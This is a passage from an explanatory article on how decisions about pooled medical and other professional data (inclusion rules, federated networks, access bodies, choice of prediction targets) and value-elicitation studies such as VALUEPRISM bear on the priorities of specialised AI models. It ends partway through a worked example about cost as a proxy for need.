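# How the governance of pooled professional data shapes the values of specialised AI models

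## Why professions pool data, and who makes the decisions

Pooled data are records that many people or institutions jointly make available for training an AI model. Hospitals pool patient records, archives pool scans of manuscripts, farms pool measurements from fields and herds, and publishers pool text. The product is usually a specialised model, which a developer trains or adapts for work in a single professional field, such as predicting a patient's next medical event or reading historical handwriting. An institution or professional that supplies records is a contributor, and a person whom a record describes is a data subject. Somebody has to decide who may use the pool, for what purpose, and how much each contributor counts. Those decisions can affect how the finished model balances competing goods. Most of the published evidence comes from medicine.

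### Why one institution has too few records

The shortage is clearest in rare diseases. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for children's doctors, gives the example of tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect that affects fewer than one in 2,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, a hospital with 4,000 births a year would expect fewer than two cases. A model trained on so few cases may miss the pattern, or may learn one hospital's habits and patient mix as if they were features of the disease. Yet rare diseases together affect 3.5 million people in the UK, according to *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), published by the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). This government-backed service dates from 2025 and aims to give approved researchers easier access to National Health Service (NHS) data.

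*Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pooling images improves a diagnostic model for the collagen VI–related dystrophies, a group of inherited muscle diseases. Specialists struggle to tell by eye, from images of stained collagen in a patient's cultured skin cells, which of three kinds of mutation caused an abnormal pattern. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 300 such images and University College London (UCL) had 31, from 90 patients in all. The team trained one model on each collection and one on both. They scored each model by its F1, averaged over the four possible labels (healthy or one of the three kinds of mutation). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's positive calls that are right and recall R is the share of true cases that it finds. The NIH model scored 0.75, the UCL model 0.58 and the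 joint model 0.82.

The test set held only 24 images, four of them from London, so on average the joint model got fewer than two more images right than the NIH model and about six more than the UCL model. UCL, the smaller partner, had much more to gain from joining, which is relevant when institutions negotiate the terms of a pool.

More images from the same laboratory would have solved only part of the problem. Another team had built an earlier model for the same diseases at a single institution, and it distinguished patients from healthy people with an F1 score of 0.95 on that institution's images. When Brull and colleagues ran it on the NIH images, which came from different microscopes, the score fell to 0.69. In *A rapid review on the application of common data models in healthcare*, von Gerich, Chomutare and colleagues (2025) warn that training on a single source can also bias a model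 in ways that harm the most vulnerable patients. An archive with letters from only a few clerks, or a farm with one soil and one climate, faces the same limits on the number and variety of its examples.

### What training is

A model of this kind is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, software predicts the answer for an example, compares its prediction with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for all the examples, often many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this method, deep learning, from ordinary programming because nobody writes a rule for recognising the disease. But people do choose which examples to include and what counts as the right answer.

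A model trained from scratch begins with random weights, so everything it learns comes from the pooled data. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the medical-records company Epic that were trained this way. The researchers turned the histories of 118 million patients into sequences of 115 billion events (diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, the passage of time). They trained the models to predict what the record showed next, which was not necessarily what the patient needed. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, Comet simulates many continuations of that patient's history and uses the share that include a stroke as the probability. Predictions improved as the models and the data grew. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though it lagged on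 outcomes for patients with high cholesterol.

Adapting an existing model takes far less data than training one from scratch. Brull and colleagues started with a network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a public collection of over 14 million labelled images, then adapted it using their 331 images. A hospital group could likewise take a general-purpose model and train it further on X-rays and scans, a step known as fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most professional bodies that want one will have to adapt somebody else's. They then inherit that developer's choices about data along with the model's weights.

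Training on human preferences usually comes later. People judge the model's answers, and the developer rewards the model for the kind they prefer. The raters' opinions shape behaviour directly, and governing the pooled records well does not protect the model from a badly chosen panel. Comet makes its predictions without task-specific fine-tuning, so any leanings it has must come mainly from the care that clinicians recorded and from how its developers selected and encoded those records.

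### Copying the records or leaving them where they are

Contributors can copy their records to one place, as they do with Cosmos, the pool behind Comet. In August 2025 Cosmos combined de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, and it linked the records of patients who had used several systems. This linking is an advantage because no single hospital can see the whole sequence of a patient's care. Brull and colleagues list the drawbacks of central pooling: privacy risks, the expense of moving data, and laws that restrict where records may go.

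In a federated network, each institution keeps its own records. A coordinator sends a copy of the model to each institution, which trains it on those records and returns only the updated weights. The coordinator combines the weights using a formula called the aggregation rule (federated averaging in the dystrophy study) and sends out the resulting model for another round of training.

Four US cancer centres have built such a network, the Cancer AI Alliance. It began with eight projects and data from more than a million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform*. Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud business, Deloitte, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Slalom have backed it with more than $40 million in funding, technology and expertise, so these companies also have a stake in it.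 Fred Hutch (2026), the alliance's coordinating centre, said that as of March 2026 its researchers were still testing whether the platform speeds up cancer research.

Keeping records at each site does not remove every risk. An attacker can sometimes infer facts about patients from the shared weights. Each site also needs its own computing equipment. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) adds that the method can introduce unexpected imbalances in a model's accuracy.

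Institutions that record the same illness differently must agree on a common format before pooling their data. Of the 69 studies that von Gerich and colleagues reviewed, 51 converted data on medicines to a shared standard and 40 converted patient demographics. If the partners leave a field out of that format, the model cannot learn from it, and nobody can use it later to check how the model treats different groups.

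Many pools are also held in a secure data environment, a controlled computing system where approved users analyse data without taking it away. The UK government's policy for England, *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022), makes these environments the default route to NHS data for research. The organisation that runs the environment controls who uses it, which data they see, what they do with the data, and what they take out. The policy follows a checklist called the Five Safes: safe settings, safe data, safe people, safe projects and safe outputs.

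The last two go beyond ordinary computer security. Every project must serve the public good, and the policy rules out access for marketing or insurance, so somebody has to judge what each project is for. Checkers must also clear everything that leaves the environment, including code and tools. Under that wording, a model trained inside the environment would need clearance too, and a model is much harder to search for traces of individuals than a table of averages.

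### The path of one record

Suppose a woman in England sees her family doctor (GP) about weak muscles. She decides what to mention and, where the rules allow it, whether to object to research on her record. The GP decides what to write down, which diagnostic code to enter and whether to refer her. These choices limit what any model can later learn about her. For this reason, an HDRS-funded project under the North Thames Genomic Medicine Service aims to improve the recording of rare-disease symptoms and diagnoses.

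The institution decides next. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each GP practice is the data controller for its patients' records, so the partners who run the practice decide what to share, set the terms and are legally responsible for the sharing, while software suppliers may act only on the partners' instructions. If the woman goes on to a hospital, the hospital makes similar decisions about its part of her medical history.

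This control may be weaker in practice than on paper. Ali, a trainee GP, cites a report by the campaigning charity Medact that analysts at some regional NHS boards were instructed to load GP data into shared software without the practices' explicit consent. The report is based on what staff told Medact and does not show how common the practice is. Ali also argues that a Health Bill from May 2026, which proposes a single record for each patient, would shift control from clinicians to politicians.

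Once the record reaches a pool, the pool's steward chooses the common format, removes names, and decides which other records to link to it. An access body then decides who may use it. For national NHS data, researchers must apply through the Data Access Request Service and pass its assessment, according to NHS England's *Secure Data Environments (SDEs)*. The developer then selects from the released data. Comet's team, for example, trained on a filtered subset of Cosmos that covered 118 million of its more than 300 million patients. The developer also chooses the quantity to predict and the tests that define success.

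Finally, the hospital or company that deploys the model decides which patients to assess, who sees the result, and how high a risk must be to trigger an alert. A 10% threshold catches more true cases than a 30% threshold but also flags more people who are well, and neither setting is a technical error. The woman whose record helped train the model made her own choice at the start, probably before anyone knew the model would exist.

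### Four arrangements for control of the pool

In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over data, on behalf of a group of beneficiaries, to whom they owe a legal duty of loyalty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) describes court oversight as a further safeguard.

A data cooperative belongs to its members, who pool their data voluntarily and control its use by voting. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares a data cooperative to a credit union, a bank that its customers own.

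An access body is a committee or authority that approves or refuses requests to use pooled data. It normally judges each request against published criteria, such as public benefit, and can attach conditions to an approval.

A federated network is a group of institutions that train a shared model while each keeps its own records. The partners agree on who may join, what they will train, and how to combine their updates.

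| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who votes or decides | To whom the decider owes a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustees, or the original holders while trustees exercise the rights | Trustees | The beneficiaries, usually the data subjects |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative, or its members | Members, by vote | The members as a group |
| Access body | A public agency or other steward, often in a secure data environment | A committee or official | The public, as the body's legal mandate defines its interest |
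| Federated network | Each institution | The partner institutions, often through a coordinating centre | One another, by contract; each also answers to its own patients or clients |

Garrido-Merchán groups trusts, cooperatives and federated consortia together as arrangements in which a community governs a shared resource that a firm or a state would otherwise control. Access bodies fit this description less well, since many are part of the state. A federated network fits only if the partners make decisions together, because the technique works equally well when one coordinator dictates the terms.

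Real schemes mix these forms. Cosmos is a central pool on a company's platform, governed by a council that the participating health systems elect. Only health systems that contribute data may use it. It resembles a cooperative of hospitals, and patients have no vote. One of Comet's authors lists the council as an affiliation, so the groups that govern the pool and build the model overlap. *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Daly, Delen and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar exchange of data for access at Oracle, another records company. It contrasts both arrangements with that of the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, where researchers who want patient-level data must pay a fee, sign an agreement and get approval from an ethics board.

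Words like "trust" and "federated" in a name are a poor guide to how data is pooled or governed. In the foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, the computer scientist Wendy Hall warns that calling something a trust is not enough, citing the controversy over plans by Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, for Toronto's waterfront. An NHS trust is an organisation that runs hospitals or other services, and has nothing to do with data trusts. Ali describes the NHS's Federated Data Platform, for which the American company Palantir won a £330 million contract in 2023, as software that connects separate NHS bodies' data for planning and operations. It is not a network for training a shared model.

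The patient, clinician, hospital, steward, access body, developer and deploying organisation may all want different things from the same records. Asking who could have refused at each step, and on whose behalf, can help show whose priorities the finished model reflects and which decisions put them there.

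## What it means to say that a medical model has values

A value priority is the relative weight a decision-maker gives to competing goods. Observers infer it from the decision-maker's choices between defensible options. The definition concerns behaviour, so it can apply to a doctor, a committee or a piece of software without requiring the software to care about anything. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) use the term "values-like" for the same reason in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*.

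Medical ethics usually describes the competing goods with four principles. Autonomy means respecting the patient's informed decisions. Beneficence means acting for the patient's benefit, and nonmaleficence means avoiding foreseeable harm. Justice means sharing benefits, risks and resources fairly. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) holds that autonomy often takes precedence when the principles conflict. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the four principles are deliberately unranked.

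### A choice that no fact settles

One of Chandak and colleagues' cases is a psychiatric emergency in which the doctor must either hold the patient involuntarily or discharge them. A hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence, because the patient gets treatment and has less opportunity to come to harm. It violates autonomy and, on the team's analysis, justice. Suppose every doctor agreed that this patient had a 5% chance of serious self-harm in the next month. Some would detain the patient and others would not, and a more accurate forecast would not settle their disagreement because, as *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* puts it, prediction and preference "answer different questions."

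A model that recommends the hold because it put the risk at 50% has made a factual error, which correct information would fix. Factual errors are harder to distinguish from differences in values where a profession disagrees about what counts as the right answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a car-accident dispute that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The judges had to choose between the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which has no cap. GPT-5 followed the governing legal doctrine every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Each departure counted as an error in the experiment, but Posner and Saran point out that a judge may be using discretion that the law allows, or pursuing justice at the expense of the formal rule. If so, some of the gap between the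 model and the judges is a difference in values.

Unequal accuracy between groups is a separate problem, for example if a model underestimates the risk of self-harm more often in men than in women. Researchers can detect this by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group, and it can happen even in a model that makes no recommendations. Two equally accurate models can also give opposite advice because one recommends detention at a lower level of risk. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) distinguishes who the patient is from what the patient wants. Basu cites earlier findings that labels for race, housing or sexual orientation changed models' recommendations, but Basu's own experiment varied only the patient's stated wishes.

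The values a model states when asked are also an unreliable guide to its choices. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave four chatbots a 57-item values questionnaire and then four dilemmas from primary care, and the choices broadly matched the questionnaire answers, but newer studies have found a gap. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. When asked whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour, people averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale and the models averaged 4.43. Despite these similar ratings, most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate it at random.

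Basu's pilot found a similar gap between acknowledging a patient's wishes and acting on them. Four models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial in which the patient stated any, but moved their advice by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The pilot used two cases, and the models rated their own advice.

### How VALUEPRISM recovers the weights

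Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas with two options each, to infer priorities from decisions alone. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the biomedical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of those they kept. Each option has tags showing whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral towards (0) each principle. Every case must involve at least two principles, and every choice must have some ethical downside.

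The team asked 12 general-purpose language models to advise on each case as an experienced physician, ten times per case. Twenty-five US physicians each answered every case once. Neither group saw the tags.

The next step is a logistic model, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options. For each principle, the researchers subtract the second option's tag from the first option's tag to get a difference, d. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, the formula is

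ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·d_A + w_B·d_B + w_N·d_N + w_J·d_J

where the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Software searches for the four weights, w, that best match a decision-maker's answers across all 50 cases. One case could never reveal them, since many sets of weights would explain a single choice.

To make the weights easier to compare, the team converts them into shares that add up to 100%, with each share proportional to exp(w / 0.262). The team chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers.

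In the psychiatric case, the hold is tagged +1 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −1 for autonomy and justice. If we assume for simplicity that discharge has the opposite tag on each principle, the differences are +2, +2, −2 and −2, and the right-hand side of the formula becomes 2 × (w_B + w_N − w_A − w_J). In terms of shares, this equals 2 × 0.262 × ln[(B × N) / (A × J)].

GPT-5.2's shares are 6.1% for autonomy, 67.6% for beneficence, 12.1% for nonmaleficence and 14.2% for justice. The ratio in the square brackets is 9.44 and its logarithm is 2.25. The result is 1.18, which corresponds to odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the hold, or a probability of 76%. The pooled physicians' shares give a ratio of 0.75 and a probability of 46%, which is slightly against the hold.

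These probabilities describe a tendency across cases with the same trade-off. On any single case, GPT-5.2 would probably give the same answer all ten times. The shares can also make differences look larger than they are. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy. But the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose an option that is one step better on beneficence and one step worse on autonomy 65% of the time, against 47% for the pooled physicians.

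### Steady models and divided physicians

Chandak and colleagues measured variation by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers to a case agree and 1 when they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models, the median case had an entropy of 0. The median for the physicians was 0.855, equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians.

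The models' written explanations covered a wider range of principles than their decisions reflected. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the relevant principles, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally, then made the same recommendation as before.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
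| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The team judged whether a model was unusual by comparing its distance from the pooled profile with individual physicians' distances from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covers 95% of physicians. The four outliers were Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, which gave autonomy weights ranging from 6.1% to 12.8%.

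Because that comparison combines all four principles, it obscures a tendency the models share. All 12 gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and none put it first. Individual physicians varied widely in the weight they gave autonomy, from 16.7% to 81.3%, but six models still fell below the lowest physician, including two that counted as within the normal range overall.

### From consistent choices to value priorities

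The inference from these results to a claim about values needs four premises:

1. Both options in each case are defensible, so choosing either one does not show ignorance.
2. The model's choices are stable, but they respond to changes in ethically relevant details.
3. The tags correctly describe what each option does to each principle.
4. A single set of weights can account for choices across different cases.

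If all of these hold, the fitted weights describe the model's value priorities.

The physicians' disagreement is good evidence that both options are defensible. Reviewers also rejected drafts in which clinical evidence, or the patient's capacity to decide, settled the matter. But some factual disagreement could remain. A model that is more optimistic than most doctors about how well involuntary treatment works would choose it more often, and that optimism would appear in the formula as a higher weight on beneficence.

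Chandak and colleagues tested stability on three models by rewording the sentences that carried the ethical content. Fewer than 9% of answers changed, compared with 3% when the team repeated the question unchanged. Reversing the meaning, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23% of answers. This supports the premise, although most answers stayed the same even when the meaning was reversed.

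Changing who speaks in a prompt can affect a model's advice more than changing the wording. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports the advice that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each gave on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm. None of them declined to commit to a recommendation when the case was written in the third person, but Claude did so in 13 cases when an anxious patient spoke in the first person. All three also recommended surgical clipping less often when the patient was the speaker. Some of this may be a proper response to the patient's fears, but a profile of a model based on third-person cases may not hold when the model talks with a patient.

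The tags are the least reliable part of the method. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all. The team then refitted the weights, replacing an original tag wherever a majority of the new raters preferred another. This changed only 38 of the 400 tags, because the originals stayed in place wherever the raters had no majority. Even so, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, and the top principle for 6. Researchers also choose which principles to include. *NurValues*, a benchmark for nursing, uses altruism, human dignity, integrity, justice and professionalism, and only justice appears on both lists.

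The comparison with physicians held up better after the retagging. Gemini and Mistral were still closest to the panel, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest from it. This is reasonable evidence that those three decide differently from this panel, but there is much weaker evidence for any exact ranking of a model's values.

The assumption of a single set of weights is also doubtful. Basu found that GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case. Results also depend on the mix of cases. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that models favoured equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient, whereas eight of the 12 models in VALUEPRISM put beneficence first. Even the physicians' profile depends on the method. A different statistical model of the same 25 people raised their estimated weight on autonomy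 from 43.7% to 55.8%. Federated networks also face the problem of how to combine several people's preferences.

Two further limits come from the design. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and do not represent American doctors in general or doctors elsewhere. When the panel had 20 members, the same test flagged three outliers instead of four. The forced choice also removes much of what good clinicians do. In a real emergency, a doctor might call the family or persuade the patient to stay voluntarily. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. The instruction therefore did not cause the models' decisiveness, but the result does not show what they would do if given a third option.

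Any profile may also become outdated quickly. The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found that autonomy had roughly doubled to 12.0%, which moved the model just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. OpenAI part-funded the research, and its model drafted the cases and was among those tested. But GPT-5.2 was the furthest from the physicians, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

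### Comparisons with the public and with judges

VALUEPRISM has no patients on its panel, and patients may not share their doctors' priorities. Patients also differ from one another. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment in scenarios of severe disability or pain. A model that always favoured either prolonging life or stopping treatment would go against the wishes of many of them.

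The nearest comparisons use members of the public imagining a decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between two kidney patients and compared their answers with people's. The models usually sided with the majority on age and drinking. They differed on family, where most people favoured the patient with more dependants but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. Across all the scenarios, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models.

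The same narrowing appears in law. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' central answers were often close to the human ones, but their answers varied much less than people's.

Professional experience can also make a difference. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges heard a war crimes appeal. The judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored sympathy and followed precedent, as law students had in the same experiment. Prompting it to behave like a federal judge did not remove the difference between it and the judges. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned from judges' official account of their work. If so, a model trained on what a profession writes about itself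 could learn different priorities from one trained on what its members do.

### When one model advises everyone

Chandak and colleagues call the main danger a deployment monoculture. As a group, the 12 models had value profiles about as varied as the physicians', but a patient normally gets advice from only the one their hospital or app uses. Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which doctors split 55 to 45. If they consult doctors, the advice they get will depend on whom they see, and those who dislike it can ask for a second opinion. If they all consult the same model, nearly all will get the same answer, even if they ask again.

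Consistency has some merit. Every physician on the panel read the same vignettes, so their disagreement reflected differences among the doctors, not the patients. A patient gains little from advice that depends on who is on duty. Variation is worth protecting when it follows the patient's own wishes, which is why Basu's finding of modest shifts is more worrying than steady answers to an identical question. A hospital could consult several models with different profiles, but someone would still have to choose them and decide how much weight to give each one.

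None of this shows that pooled records give a model its values. The 12 models in VALUEPRISM were general-purpose systems, and the study did not trace their priorities to any part of their training. Basu likewise could not tell whether GPT-5.2's more aggressive advice in cardiology came from its training data or from later training on human preferences.

VALUEPRISM also cannot test a model like Comet, which makes no recommendations. Any priorities in such a model lie in what its developers chose to predict as a proxy for need and in the threshold for an alert. Even a technical-looking score can involve a value judgement. Judging whose diabetes is better controlled, for example, means balancing conflicting priorities, so Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, had five commercial models compare pairs of synthetic glucose records.

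There is better evidence that training examples can change a model's choices. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small set of human kidney decisions, which often brought the models' answers closer to people's and made them more likely to express indecision. Those examples were survey answers that researchers had selected for the purpose, whereas hospital records contain decisions that clinicians made for many other reasons, including cost, habit and the number of free beds.

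## How decisions about data become priorities in a model

Decisions about a data pool can affect a model's behaviour through five routes. The table separates what experiments have shown about each route from what researchers still have to infer.

| Decision | How it reaches the model | What experiments show | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to include | People with longer records supply more training examples | Changing the mix changes accuracy | That it changes value priorities |
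| What professionals did in the past | The model learns to reproduce recorded events | Models reproduce real rates of tests and prescriptions | That these habits carry over into advice |
| What to predict | Users rank people by the predicted quantity | Changing the quantity changes who qualifies for help | How often hospitals now choose a poor proxy |
| Whose ratings and answers to use | Training imitates or rewards them | Changing the written answers changes a general model's stances | How far physicians' ratings have moved medical models in use |
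| Which uses to approve | Approval settles which models exist and what their outputs trigger | No direct test | The whole link |

### Which people and institutions the pool includes

The first decision is whose records to include. Waxler and colleagues built Comet only from the records of people who were adults on January 1, 2012, and had at least two face-to-face visits within two years at contributing health systems. They wanted records detailed enough to learn from, but the age rule excluded everyone born after January 1, 1994, and the visit rule excluded people who rarely see a doctor.

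Epic, which now calls the series Curiosity, has since dropped the age rule. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor built from the records of 191 million patients, 49 million of them under 18. The paper scores the model by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the event than to one who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Including children made it possible to predict their risks, and for asthma attacks the model did about as well in children as in adults. For sickle cell crises, however, it scored between 0.82 and 0.85 in children, against 0.92 in adults.

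Patients inside the pool do not count equally either. Developers often join all the histories end to end and cut training passages from the result, so a patient with 10,000 coded items supplies about 100 times as many training examples as a patient with 100. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, make this weighting adjustable. If patient i supplies M_i examples, that patient's target share of the training is

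M_i^α / (sum of M_j^α over all patients)

where the developer picks α between 0 and 1. With only those two patients in the pool, the longer record gets 99% of the training at α = 1, 91% at α = 0.5 and half at α = 0. The formula is a voting rule for patients, although developers may see it as a technical setting.

Placidi and colleagues trained small models on records from a Boston hospital and compared ways of sampling and arranging the records. Their best method raised F1 by 9.3% relative to the usual approach, with the same model design and no extra data. Part of that gain could have come from stopping the model from reading across the boundary between two patients' records. But in four further settings, the method also scored 8.2% higher than a version that already had that safeguard.

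Adding records from another institution can improve a model more than adding volume. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combined records from over three million patients in Taiwan and two million in the United States. When data were scarce, adding the other country's records improved predictions, whereas repeating one site's records helped little. The team first had to decide which codes meant the same thing, since one drug might have a single code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. Where no official conversion existed, they asked a language model to propose matches and kept those it rated at medium or high confidence. Once codes are merged, the model can no longer learn the local distinctions between them.

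All these experiments measured accuracy. A model that learns mostly from heavy users of hospitals might come to treat intensive care as normal, but none of the three teams tested for that.

### Which past decisions the records contain

An event model learns from a simple penalty. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next event, and the training software penalises it by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the event that actually came next. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records up to today, and their doctors then prescribed drug A to 700 of them and drug B to 300. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

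−[0.7 ln(q) + 0.3 ln(1 − q)]

which is smallest when q = 0.7. The model therefore learns the doctors' split. It would learn the same split if B were the better drug and doctors avoided it because of its price, an insurer's rule or habit.

Tests of trained models fit this account. Waxler and colleagues had Comet simulate a year of care for 20,000 patients, and the simulated frequencies of diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory tests and procedures agreed strongly with the actual frequencies for the same patients. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports correlations above 0.98 between simulated and real rates for a different model. The developers trained that model on records from 2011 to 2022, then further on 2022 alone to fit recent practice. Their choice of years also determined which doctors' habits the model would reproduce.

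Comet's largest version, with one billion weights, reached an AUROC of 0.77 in predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.72 for the best model the team built for that task alone. The new Curiosity model reached 0.80. But readmission depends partly on somebody's decision to admit the patient.

A blood lactate result exists only if a clinician ordered the test, perhaps because the patient looked ill or because local protocol required it. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which, for most common laboratory tests, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival regardless of the result. If a developer fills in missing results with a code such as −1, the model can use that code as a sign of whether a clinician was worried enough to order the test.

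Shahin and colleagues prove that observational records alone cannot separate the biology of a disease from medical habit, even when hospitals with different practices are compared. Two hospitals' records can look identical although their mixes of patients differ. In the team's worked example, this produces a gap of 9.6 percentage points in outcomes, even though the disease works identically at both hospitals. Matching results do not prove that a model has found biology, either. Testing every patient removes the clinician's choice of whom to test and, under some further conditions, makes the separation possible. A pool's steward could therefore help by asking contributors to measure a few things routinely. The result is mathematical and applies to a class of models, and the team did not test it on a trained system.

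The same doubt affects one of Comet's more impressive results. For most of the liver, pancreas and rheumatic diseases in the study, the model flagged more than a quarter of patients as at risk weeks before their diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it detected disease early or picked up signs that doctors had already begun to investigate. A model that relied on those signs would miss patients whose doctors did not yet suspect anything.

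Sicker people tend to see doctors more often, which also affects the data a model learns from. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) treats this as a separate bias from the clinician's choice of whom to test. Both increase the weight that long records already have in training. Billing and coding practices also affect the records, and *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that the effects are partly entangled, which makes any one of them hard to correct.

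### Why predicting care is different from recommending it

A model can perfectly predict what happens in practice and still be a bad guide to treatment. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 40% to 30% in severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% in mildly ill ones, but the records omit severity. Doctors give the drug to 80 severely ill and 20 mildly ill patients, and withhold it from 20 severely ill and 80 mildly ill ones. The stroke rate is then 25% with the drug and 16% without it. A model trained on these records would correctly predict more strokes among patients prescribed the drug, and anyone who took that prediction as advice would withhold a drug that lowers the risk in both groups.

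Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that predicting what follows a recorded change of treatment differs from estimating the effect of making that change. Waxler and colleagues left questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" to future work. In NEJM AI's *Epic’s Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026), Epic's Seth Hain also stresses caution about clinical interventions and causality over correlation.

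Treating common practice as the standard is a value judgement. In the example of drugs A and B, a hospital could use the 70% figure to stock its pharmacy without endorsing anyone's choices. But if its software displayed A as the suggested treatment, the majority's past habit would become a recommendation to every later patient, including those who would have preferred B. This distinction matters in practice because the pool behind Comet already supplies clinicians with a feature called Best Care Choices for My Patient.

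### Which target the model predicts

The best evidence that choosing what a model predicts can change who gets care comes from an older and simpler kind of model. Some American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a proxy for need.

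Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One lives near a clinic and has good insurance, and her care cost $12,000 last year. The other has trouble getting time off work and missed several appointments, and her care cost $7,000. If these patterns continue, an accurate model will predict costs of about $12,000 for the first patient and $7,000 for the second. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 will admit only the first. If the model had predicted the number of active illnesses instead, both patients would have had the same score.

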